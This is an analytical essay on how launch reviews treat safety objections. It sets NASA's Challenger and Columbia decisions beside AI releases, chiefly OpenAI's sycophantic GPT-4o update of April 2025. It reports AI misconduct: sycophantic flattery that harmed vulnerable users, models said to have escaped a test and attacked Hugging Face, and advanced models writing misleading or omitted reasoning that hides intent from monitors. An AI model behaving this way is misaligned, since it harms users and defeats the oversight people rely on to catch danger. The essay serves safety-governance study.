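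An objector in an AI launch review usually depends on other people in the same way. Suppose the tester in the imagined review found the true rates, three bad conversations in forty for the new version and one in forty for the old. To have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, she would need about 300 conversations with each version. At ten minutes each, they would take 100 hours, all before Thursday. She may get her proof if the chair grants her a few colleagues and another week, but not if the chair wants proof before granting them.

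### What safe landings prove

Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had decided that foam was not dangerous, and how it reached that decision made it much harder for engineers to prove otherwise. The shuttle's original specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris, and its designers had assumed that only tiny pieces would ever hit the heat shield. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat shield so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had trouble clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known this would happen.

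But the shuttle had landed safely, and so did the next ones. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers and managers increasingly saw foam loss as inevitable and as a matter of repairing tiles between flights. Arnold Aldrich was the programme manager, and nobody mentioned the O-rings to him on the night before Challenger's launch. He even cited foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the programme handled risk.

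Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who studied the Challenger decision, called this process the normalization of deviance. People in an organisation see a departure from what they designed or expected, find a reason to accept it, and then treat it as normal. The same steps recur in her history of the O-rings. A sign of danger appears, and officials acknowledge that it may raise the risk. Engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk based on the review, and the shuttle flies. Its safe return then becomes evidence in the next review. Nobody needs to break a rule or hide anything, because each decision looks reasonable given the one before. The Columbia board adopted Vaughan's phrase in a chapter comparing the two accidents.

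NASA had a rule that put the burden of proof on the launch side. If managers classed a problem as an "In-Flight Anomaly", someone had to resolve it, or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle, before the next launch. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge near the point where the tank joins the shuttle. Managers classed it as an anomaly and then closed the case because technicians had repaired the tiles, although nobody had stopped the foam from coming off. After foam came off again in 1992, one office called the damage an accepted risk, and so acknowledged that one existed, while another said that foam was not a safety issue at all.

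In October 2002 a chunk of foam from the same ramp hit a solid rocket booster and left a dent 3 inches deep in the booster's own foam. The film analysts recommended classing the loss as an anomaly. This time the managers declined, and asked the tank's engineers to find the cause and report back on 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so two crews flew before anyone had to explain the problem. By not classing the loss as an anomaly, the managers had avoided the rule that would have made them prove the shuttle safe.

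At the readiness review for the November flight, the tank's engineers argued that foam had never threatened a flight. A NASA manager recalled in an e-mail that they were "severely wire brushed" over the claim, and the head of safety asked for a fresh assessment of the hazard, but the managers cleared the flight anyway. Ham had attended that review. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she told her superior that the argument had been that nothing had changed and that there had been no serious damage in 112 flights. She added, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The board concluded that she was mainly worried about whether the argument would hold up for the next launch. She saw that the case for safety was weak, but this did not make her doubt that Columbia was safe.

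Those safe landings were weak evidence that the foam was harmless. Before Columbia, NASA knew of four flights on which foam had come off that ramp, and the board later found two more on film. If each such loss had a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle, all four flights would still have landed safely about 66% of the time, and all six about 53% of the time. A safe record of that length would therefore be unsurprising whether the risk was zero or one in ten.

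The 112 flights are better evidence. Debris had caused some damage on every one of them, so they show that ordinary hits were rarely fatal. But they cannot rule out a risk of about 2.7% per flight, because a shuttle with that risk would still survive 112 flights about one time in twenty. They show less about the piece that hit Columbia, which was much larger than the usual debris.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near-misses. In one experiment, participants including students and NASA staff and contractors rated a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than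 the one whose mission failed.

In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover with a dust storm forecast or leave it parked. Dillon and Tinsley told everyone the same odds of damage, but those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed felt the danger was lower and were more willing to drive.

The result is harder to apply to NASA because the choices were hypothetical, with no crew at risk, and because the participants knew the odds. Past escapes therefore gave them no new information and should not have changed their choice. Shuttle managers did not know the odds, so a safe landing was real evidence, though weaker than they thought. The experiments still suggest that people rely on a safe record even when it provides no information, which is a reason to suspect that they overrate it when it provides a little.

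In later work, published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who imagined that earlier hurricanes had left their home untouched became less inclined to protect themselves against the next one. If the story included a sign of how close the damage had come, such as a fallen tree, the effect weakened or reversed. An objector can therefore point to such signs, as Boisjoly did with his photographs of blackened grease, though they did not persuade his managers.

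AI developers also build up records of releases that went well, but these are weaker evidence than NASA's record in at least one respect. Technicians inspected every returning shuttle and counted the marks on its tiles. A chat model can harm a user in a private conversation that no one at the company reads, so an absence of reported harm may only mean that nobody looked.

### The cost of speaking

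After the refusal, Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. In it he cited the NASA posters that told staff to say so if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads. Other members of the Debris Assessment Team, asked why they had not been more vocal, said they feared that managers and peers would single them out for ridicule.

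These accounts come from people explaining their own silence after a disaster, so they may make the speakers look better than they should. But fear of speaking up is common in ordinary workplaces too. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published a study based on interviews with 40 employees of consulting, media, financial and drug companies. 85% of the employees recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss, and their most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. The sample is small, and the study measures what people remembered, not what would have happened if they had spoken up.

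Requiring proof makes objecting riskier. An engineer who says "I am worried, and I can't tell you how likely it is" has given the review true and useful information. If the meeting treats it as a failed attempt at proof, he looks incompetent as well as disloyal, and next time he will probably wait for better evidence. Some objections then never reach the review, and the people in charge can honestly report that nobody objected.

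This loss to the group is easier to measure in the laboratory. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. No member had enough information to identify the best candidate alone, so the group could do so only by combining what its members knew. The researchers compared groups whose members had all favoured the same wrong candidate before the discussion with groups whose members had disagreed.

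The groups that started out in agreement almost never found the best candidate. Those with some disagreement found it significantly more often, even when every member had started out wrong, and did better still when one member had favoured the best candidate from the start. Most of the benefit came from longer and more intense discussion, and some of it from less one-sided discussion.

Even mistaken dissenters helped the groups in the experiment. An objector in a launch review may likewise be wrong about the danger and still prompt the group to bring out facts that only one member had. If the chair demands proof of harm and asks only whether the objector has established her claim, the review loses this benefit, because the discussion ends when the answer is no. However, the experiment's participants had no boss in the room and nothing to lose by disagreeing, so it measured the value of dissent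 only under those conditions.

In another study, published in 2003, Laura Kray and Adam Galinsky used Carter Racing, a business-school exercise that Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin wrote as a disguised version of the Challenger decision. A racing team has to decide whether to race on a cold day after a series of engine failures. Students are given the temperatures only for the races in which the engine failed and have to ask for the rest, much as the engineers at Thiokol would have had to compile the flights without damage. Groups were more likely to look for evidence against their first inclination, and to decide against racing, if they had first read an unrelated story that made them think about how things might have turned out differently. So groups may fail to ask for missing data even when asking is easy and no manager refuses.

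### Warnings inside OpenAI in 2026

The nearest recent parallel to the refused pictures comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report republished by DT Next in September 2026, describes two employees who had e-mailed top executives months earlier. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

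The *Times* had seen messages between the employees and executives, so the evidence for the warnings goes beyond the employees' memories. However, the employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development.

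The employees wanted something similar to what the Columbia engineers wanted. Monitoring a test can show whether a model is doing something dangerous. Without it, a person who suspects danger has little evidence and no record of trouble from the tests to point to. Published accounts of the e-mails do not detail what the employees proposed, so they do not establish that better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

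Evidence of this kind also seems to be getting harder to obtain from the models. Developers have long relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to those sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes omit this reasoning or write a misleading version of it. An objector who relied on such text to show that a model meant to break a rule might find nothing incriminating even if she was right.

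Mills reported that many of the employees no longer believed the newest models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would put profits first. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a delay it had already accepted in training a recent model. The worry is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance because several employees shared it, but they are unnamed, and their beliefs about what executives would do are predictions.

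Other former staff have described earlier warnings. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, published in The Indian Express, cites five people who said that colleagues had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Those concerns were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's technology, which is a different question from whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI said that it invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working.

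In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

The reports show that some OpenAI staff raised safety concerns in writing before a serious incident, and that at least one reply they received was about the schedule. None of the reports describes a launch review from the inside. The exchange about monitoring was about how tests were conducted, and it is unclear whether any executive asked the two employees to prove that harm would follow. An answer about the schedule may be worse than a demand for proof, because it gives the objector nothing to prove. The reports also don't show how often OpenAI or any other developer has accepted such warnings, and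 reporters are less likely to hear about those cases.

At least one such warning did succeed. The same *Times* report attributes OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra to security concerns that its own researchers had raised. Nobody outside the company knows how much evidence those researchers had to bring, or whether they would have prevailed before the Hugging Face attack.

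## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An earlier OpenAI release is better documented publicly than the warnings of 2026. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. On 2 May OpenAI published a post-mortem that described the tests, its testers' doubts and the decision it had faced. That November, *New York Times* reporters published a second account, drawing on interviews with employees, that differs from OpenAI's on what the testers had warned about.

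### What changed in training

OpenAI trains such an update in two stages. Staff first take a base model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

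The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user asks whether his bad business idea is good, and the model can answer honestly or flatter him. Suppose the primary signal gives the honest answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of w, the total score is

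(1 − w) × primary signal + w × user feedback

With a weight of 20% on user feedback, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, 0.64 to 0.58. Another change, also harmless by itself, might lower the primary signal's score for the honest answer from 0.7 to 0.6. Without user feedback, the honest answer would still score higher, 0.6 to 0.5. With both changes, the flattering answer would score higher, 0.58 to 0.56. A team that tested each change separately would have found no problem.

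The true weights are not public, and user feedback may not be the whole cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the user's prompt. The tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model after the later stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that fine-tuning on example answers, which comes before any reward signal, generally added the most to social forms of sycophancy such as excessive validation. Neither study covered GPT-4o, so OpenAI may still be right about its own model.

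OpenAI could only tentatively explain why the model misbehaved, even with the training records and a week of hindsight. Testers who had only the finished model could hardly have explained it in a review before launch.

### What the tests showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those that tested behaviour. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this research part of the launch process. Yet OpenAI had instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave.

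The small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their *Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that, in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team.

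According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style.

The existing tests for sycophancy might not have caught this problem. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two public sets of test questions. Anthropic's questions check whether a model echoes the user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and a model could pass while praising every business plan it was given. Someone would probably have had to write new questions to measure what bothered the testers. A few hundred prompts with poor ideas or reckless plans, given to the old and new versions, would have been a start.

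### Release and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI expected users to find the update fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In a more worrying case cited by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

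By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared copies of the old and new instructions that an outsider had extracted. The old instructions told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new ones told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old wording, but the company later said the wording was not the cause and the new prompt was a stopgap.

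OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on Monday 28 April, and the process took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman posted that the update had been completely rolled back for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Fortune. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

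### The question OpenAI faced

OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that before the launch it had considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good results from the evaluations and the A/B test. It launched because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The word "withhold" makes launching the default, so the good test results appear as evidence against the testers, although no test had measured what made them uneasy. "Only" implies that testers' judgment is not enough to stop a launch without other support, and "subjective" implies that the missing support is a measurement.

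The testers could not have met that standard, because OpenAI used hands-on testing to catch problems that evaluations and A/B tests might miss. When it caught one, those measurements would show nothing wrong. If testers need a measurement to support their objection, they can stop only the launches that the measurements might have stopped anyway.

On the same facts, one could also ask whether OpenAI should release an update that experienced testers find odd when it has no test for what bothers them. This question is slanted too, because it makes holding the update the default. Someone still has to decide whether to release or hold the update if nobody can explain the oddness before the release date.

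OpenAI wrote its version of the question a week after the launch, in a post criticising its own decision, so the review itself may have used different words. The company may even have chosen "only" and "subjective" to show how it had undervalued the testers. But the decision matched the wording, because OpenAI launched the update on the basis of user approval while the testers' doubts remained unexplained.

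OpenAI's decision to launch the update can be defended. Every update to a chatbot's personality changes its tone, and experienced testers may dislike changes that most users welcome. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. If they feel uneasy about the next update, the chance that it is faulty rises from 10% to about 23%. Most updates that worried the testers would be sound, and a developer that held all of them indefinitely would lose many good ones. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raised false alarms, and it may not have known, because GPT-4o had had so few major updates.

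On those numbers, though, the testers' unease more than doubled the chance of a serious fault. The A/B result was little reason to lower the estimate again, since users may well like a model that flatters them. Even a 23% chance would justify spending a few days finding out what the testers had noticed. The company had not announced the update, so a short delay would not have broken a public promise.

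The testers could also have objected without predicting harm, by arguing that the update violated OpenAI's Model Spec, which already ruled out sycophancy. Allan McDonald made a similar objection before the Challenger launch, when he argued that the forecast temperature was outside the range for which the motor was qualified. If anyone at OpenAI had made this argument, the people who favored launching would have had to show that the update followed the spec, and they had no test that could show it. But someone would first have had to identify the problem as sycophancy, and the two accounts of the review differ on whether anyone did.

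### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI said in the post-mortem that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that nobody had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of the update. The testers were more concerned with tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which did the hands-on check. A member told them that the team had said HH felt off. According to the reporters, the team found the version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters write that when the time came to decide, "performance metrics won out over vibes".

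In both accounts, experienced staff were uneasy before the launch, people at OpenAI were already discussing sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The accounts may also describe the same complaint in different words. A tester who says the model gushes at users is commenting on its tone, and a colleague could record the remark as a style issue without thinking of sycophancy as a safety problem. OpenAI's denial covers only what testers explicitly flagged in hands-on testing, so it could be accurate even if the same people were discussing sycophancy by name on Slack.

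The published accounts don't make clear when the Slack channel opened, although the reporters mention it before they mention the launch. They also don't make clear whether anyone involved in the decision read the channel. They don't include the messages or name who approved the release, which Georgetown Law listed among the open questions three months later.

OpenAI has a reason to describe the warning as vague, since that makes its mistake look more excusable, and employees speaking after a public failure may remember their warning as clearer than it was. The *Times*, which is suing OpenAI, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval. The channel's existence is hard to dismiss because three people support it, and it fits with OpenAI's admission of earlier discussions. Some staff had probably recognised the problem as sycophancy before the launch,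 but it is less certain that they described it that way to the decision-makers.

If the testers said only that something felt off, they gave the review nothing to check, and it would have been useful to ask them for examples. If they said that the model validated users too much, the launch side could have tested that within days. Neither account mentions a request for examples or a test, and in both the launch went ahead without the launch side having to find out what the testers meant.

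### How far the Challenger parallel goes

In both decisions, people with long experience of the product judged that something was wrong but could not quantify it, while those who favoured launching could point to a record that looked good. This evidence did not answer the objection in either case. Shuttles had landed safely in warmer weather, and the A/B test had shown that users liked HH.

The engineers at Thiokol gave a far more specific warning. They named the part that might fail, explained how cold would slow it down, and recommended a minimum temperature of 53°F. Even the stronger account of the GPT-4o warning describes a fault in the model's manner, and no published account reports that a tester predicted harm to anyone. The OpenAI launch is therefore a better example of a review that did not develop a vague objection than of one that rejected a well-supported objection.

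The objectors also had different formal powers. Thiokol's managers could veto the launch, and the objection failed only when they reversed their recommendation. OpenAI's testers could only inform the decision, so the company could release the update without persuading them.

Unlike NASA, OpenAI could also undo its decision. That justifies a lower standard of proof for launching a chatbot update than for launching a crew, provided the developer finds out quickly when something goes wrong. OpenAI did, because the flattery was so blatant that users mocked it.

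This protection was limited. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored an update from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too "sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI went back to GG anyway because it had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose by going back further. GG was less conspicuously sycophantic than HH, and ChatGPT did not get a new default model until August.

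In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked staff to look into it. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, the kind of harm that such a model might cause. A rollback cannot restore the health of someone who gave up medication because a chatbot encouraged it, and it happens only if the developer notices a problem.

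The harm is hard to compare with that of the Challenger disaster, which killed seven people at once and whose cause investigators established. HH was in general use for only a few days, and nobody has published a count of the people it hurt. The larger figures concern GPT-4o as a whole. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, citing *Wall Street Journal* figures, links long exchanges with GPT-4o to seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. It adds that the reports do not establish causation and that at least 13 lawsuits have followed.

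These cases can't be blamed on the April launch review. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose case is among the best known, had already started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, and he took his own life in April 2025. But the cases do show that an overly agreeable chatbot could plausibly do serious harm, which a tester would have had to argue to turn an objection about tone into one about safety.

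### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI pledged to let qualitative evidence of bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy to its launch tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

OpenAI didn't say how strong a tester's concern must be to block a launch, how many testers must share it, or who decides whether those in favor of launching have answered it. A reviewer could therefore judge a qualitative warning too weak and approve the launch without breaking the promise. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent check.

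The promise to test for sycophancy is the easiest to verify. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which came out in August. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI said it was still working out how to measure emotional dependence, and by October it had added tests for this and for conversations with users who show signs of mental illness.

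Those tests were soon part of a harder decision, OpenAI's November release of GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational chat model. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the share of answers in deliberately difficult conversations that complied with OpenAI's policies. The table shows the share that did not comply, calculated from those figures.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant, November |
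|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 74.9% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% |

The new model broke the mental health policy about twice as often on this test as the model it replaced, and the emotional reliance policy about four times as often. OpenAI called both changes slight regressions and launched the model. In OpenAI's A/B test, the new model looked slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, though the company had low statistical confidence in both results. It said it would keep investigating after the launch.

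OpenAI had an arguable case for launching. The new model was much better than the August version, its scores on several other safety tests had improved, and the test conversations were far more difficult than ordinary ones. But OpenAI had measured declines in the two areas for which it had just built tests, and it launched anyway. If those in favor of launching had needed to show that the update was no worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, they would have failed. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the declines were because OpenAI published very little about what the tests contain, as Willison complained.

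OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. No published evidence ties the memo to the decision on GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) shows a similar pattern. By then the company had built better tests, in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also reported that GPT-5.5 seemed to make up facts more often than its predecessor on typical ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI had promised to treat this kind of problem as a reason to block a launch. The company suspected that its method of anonymising conversations had produced false positives,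 and said that it would investigate. That explanation may be right, but OpenAI released the model before checking it.

OpenAI took longer to withdraw GPT-4o itself. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company planned to retire it when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. After users objected strongly, it kept the model available to paying subscribers until February 2026. GPT-4o still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models, and about 800,000 people were using it. OpenAI's promise about launches did not strictly apply to withdrawing a model, but user preference again outweighed a known behaviour problem.

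Tom's Hardware reports that outside researchers found GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol better behaved than earlier models, but sycophancy has not disappeared. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models in long conversations, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, failed 27.4% of the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. When instructed to put accuracy first, it failed 3.1%. But the same instruction raised its failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% in 110 scenarios that tested whether a model could still give support when it was warranted. A developer can therefore overcorrect, and a single score may not capture the balance testers are judging when they call a model too warm or too cold. In the same study, 94% of the cited sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply, so a tester who tried only one question at a time would have missed most of them.

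OpenAI came closest to keeping its promise when it held GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, since exceeding what users have authorised is a behavioural fault. But the researchers who raised concerns about that model may have had test results to show. No published case shows OpenAI holding a release because expert testers disliked a model that had passed its tests and pleased its users. Such a hold could easily stay private, since a company has no reason to disclose a delay to an unannounced update.

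## What an A/B test can show about harm

OpenAI launched the April 2025 update largely because users in its A/B test liked it, and they probably did like it. Because users are randomly assigned, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the update. But the developer may have measured something other than the harm, such as users' approval, or measured the harm in too few people to detect it. A test with both problems needs both a better measure and more users.

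### Approval and flattery

Ratings and return visits can rise because a model flatters people. Someone who asks for advice usually lacks an outside view, so they can't easily tell good advice from agreeable advice. Users also rate an answer before they have acted on it, and bad advice may harm someone other than the user. A user who starts relying on a chatbot instead of friends will come back more often, and that will count as a success in the A/B test.

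*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats those who received endorsement rated themselves 13% more likely to return. Participants who received endorsement also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends than those who received criticism. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

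An A/B test of those two chatbots would have favoured the one that left people less willing to repair a quarrel. But the researchers compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot. Two versions of a real product would differ much less.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,364 Americans. Participants either discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or, in the control group, used none. Those with the sycophantic AI consistently felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful, but they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people.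 Still, ratings collected after each conversation would have favored the sycophantic AI.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. They were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

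The pattern also appears in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the AI. When users left feedback, they gave these exchanges a thumbs-up more often than average. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Some may also sincerely want to defer to the AI.

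However, users do not always prefer more flattery, and a flattering model does not always distort their decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some first talked to a standard chatbot, and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, and favoured arguments for whatever the participant was leaning towards. Even so, on average it moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, probably because it also gave them useful information. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

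Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) judged answers that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. In most conditions they found the moderately affirming answers warmest, which suggests that approval usually peaks there, but for arguments in personal relationships, warmth rose again at the most sycophantic level.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that making a model more sycophantic barely changed users' approval of it. They gave one model different instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers to factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They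 rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and the most sycophantic version about the same as the one without special instructions. These participants were discussing opinions, so they never saw the factual errors, but an A/B test that relied on their ratings would have missed that the most sycophantic version gave up most of its correct answers under pressure. The accurate version may have scored badly because of its tone, which the researchers did not vary separately.

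These results are consistent with each other if approval rises as a model becomes more agreeable, then levels off or falls. A developer therefore can't tell from ratings alone whether an update is too sycophantic. If the *New York Times* account of the April 2025 tests is right, users had not yet tired of the flattery when OpenAI made its decision.

One remedy is to ask users directly about the fault. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about a chatbot's uncritical agreement and fawning. The bots designed to be sycophantic scored more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than the others. A developer could easily add such questions to an A/B test. But the experiment used bots designed to be very different from each other, and two candidate updates would be harder to tell apart. Users may also miss sycophancy unless the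 questions are specific. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

### Harms too rare for the test

Suppose the developer has found the right measure and can count the users whom an update harms. If the harm strikes a proportion p of users, the chance that a test with n users includes no cases is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence when nobody was harmed, statisticians set that chance to 5%:

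(1 − p)^n = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect drug companies to use it for side effects that no trial patient had.

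If a test of 10,000 users finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025, that rate would mean 150,000 people harmed.

Suppose instead that the rate is 1 in 10,000. The chance that a test of 10,000 users includes no cases of the harm is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. After release, the same harm would affect 50,000 people. The developer would need about 30,000 test users for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and someone would still have to notice it and suspect that the update caused it.

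*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any claim of "no serious adverse effects" by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. The same questions apply to chatbots. If monitoring would catch only one in ten cases, the chance that the test of 10,000 users finds none rises from 37% to about 90%. A five-day trial will miss a harm that takes three weeks to develop, however many people take part.

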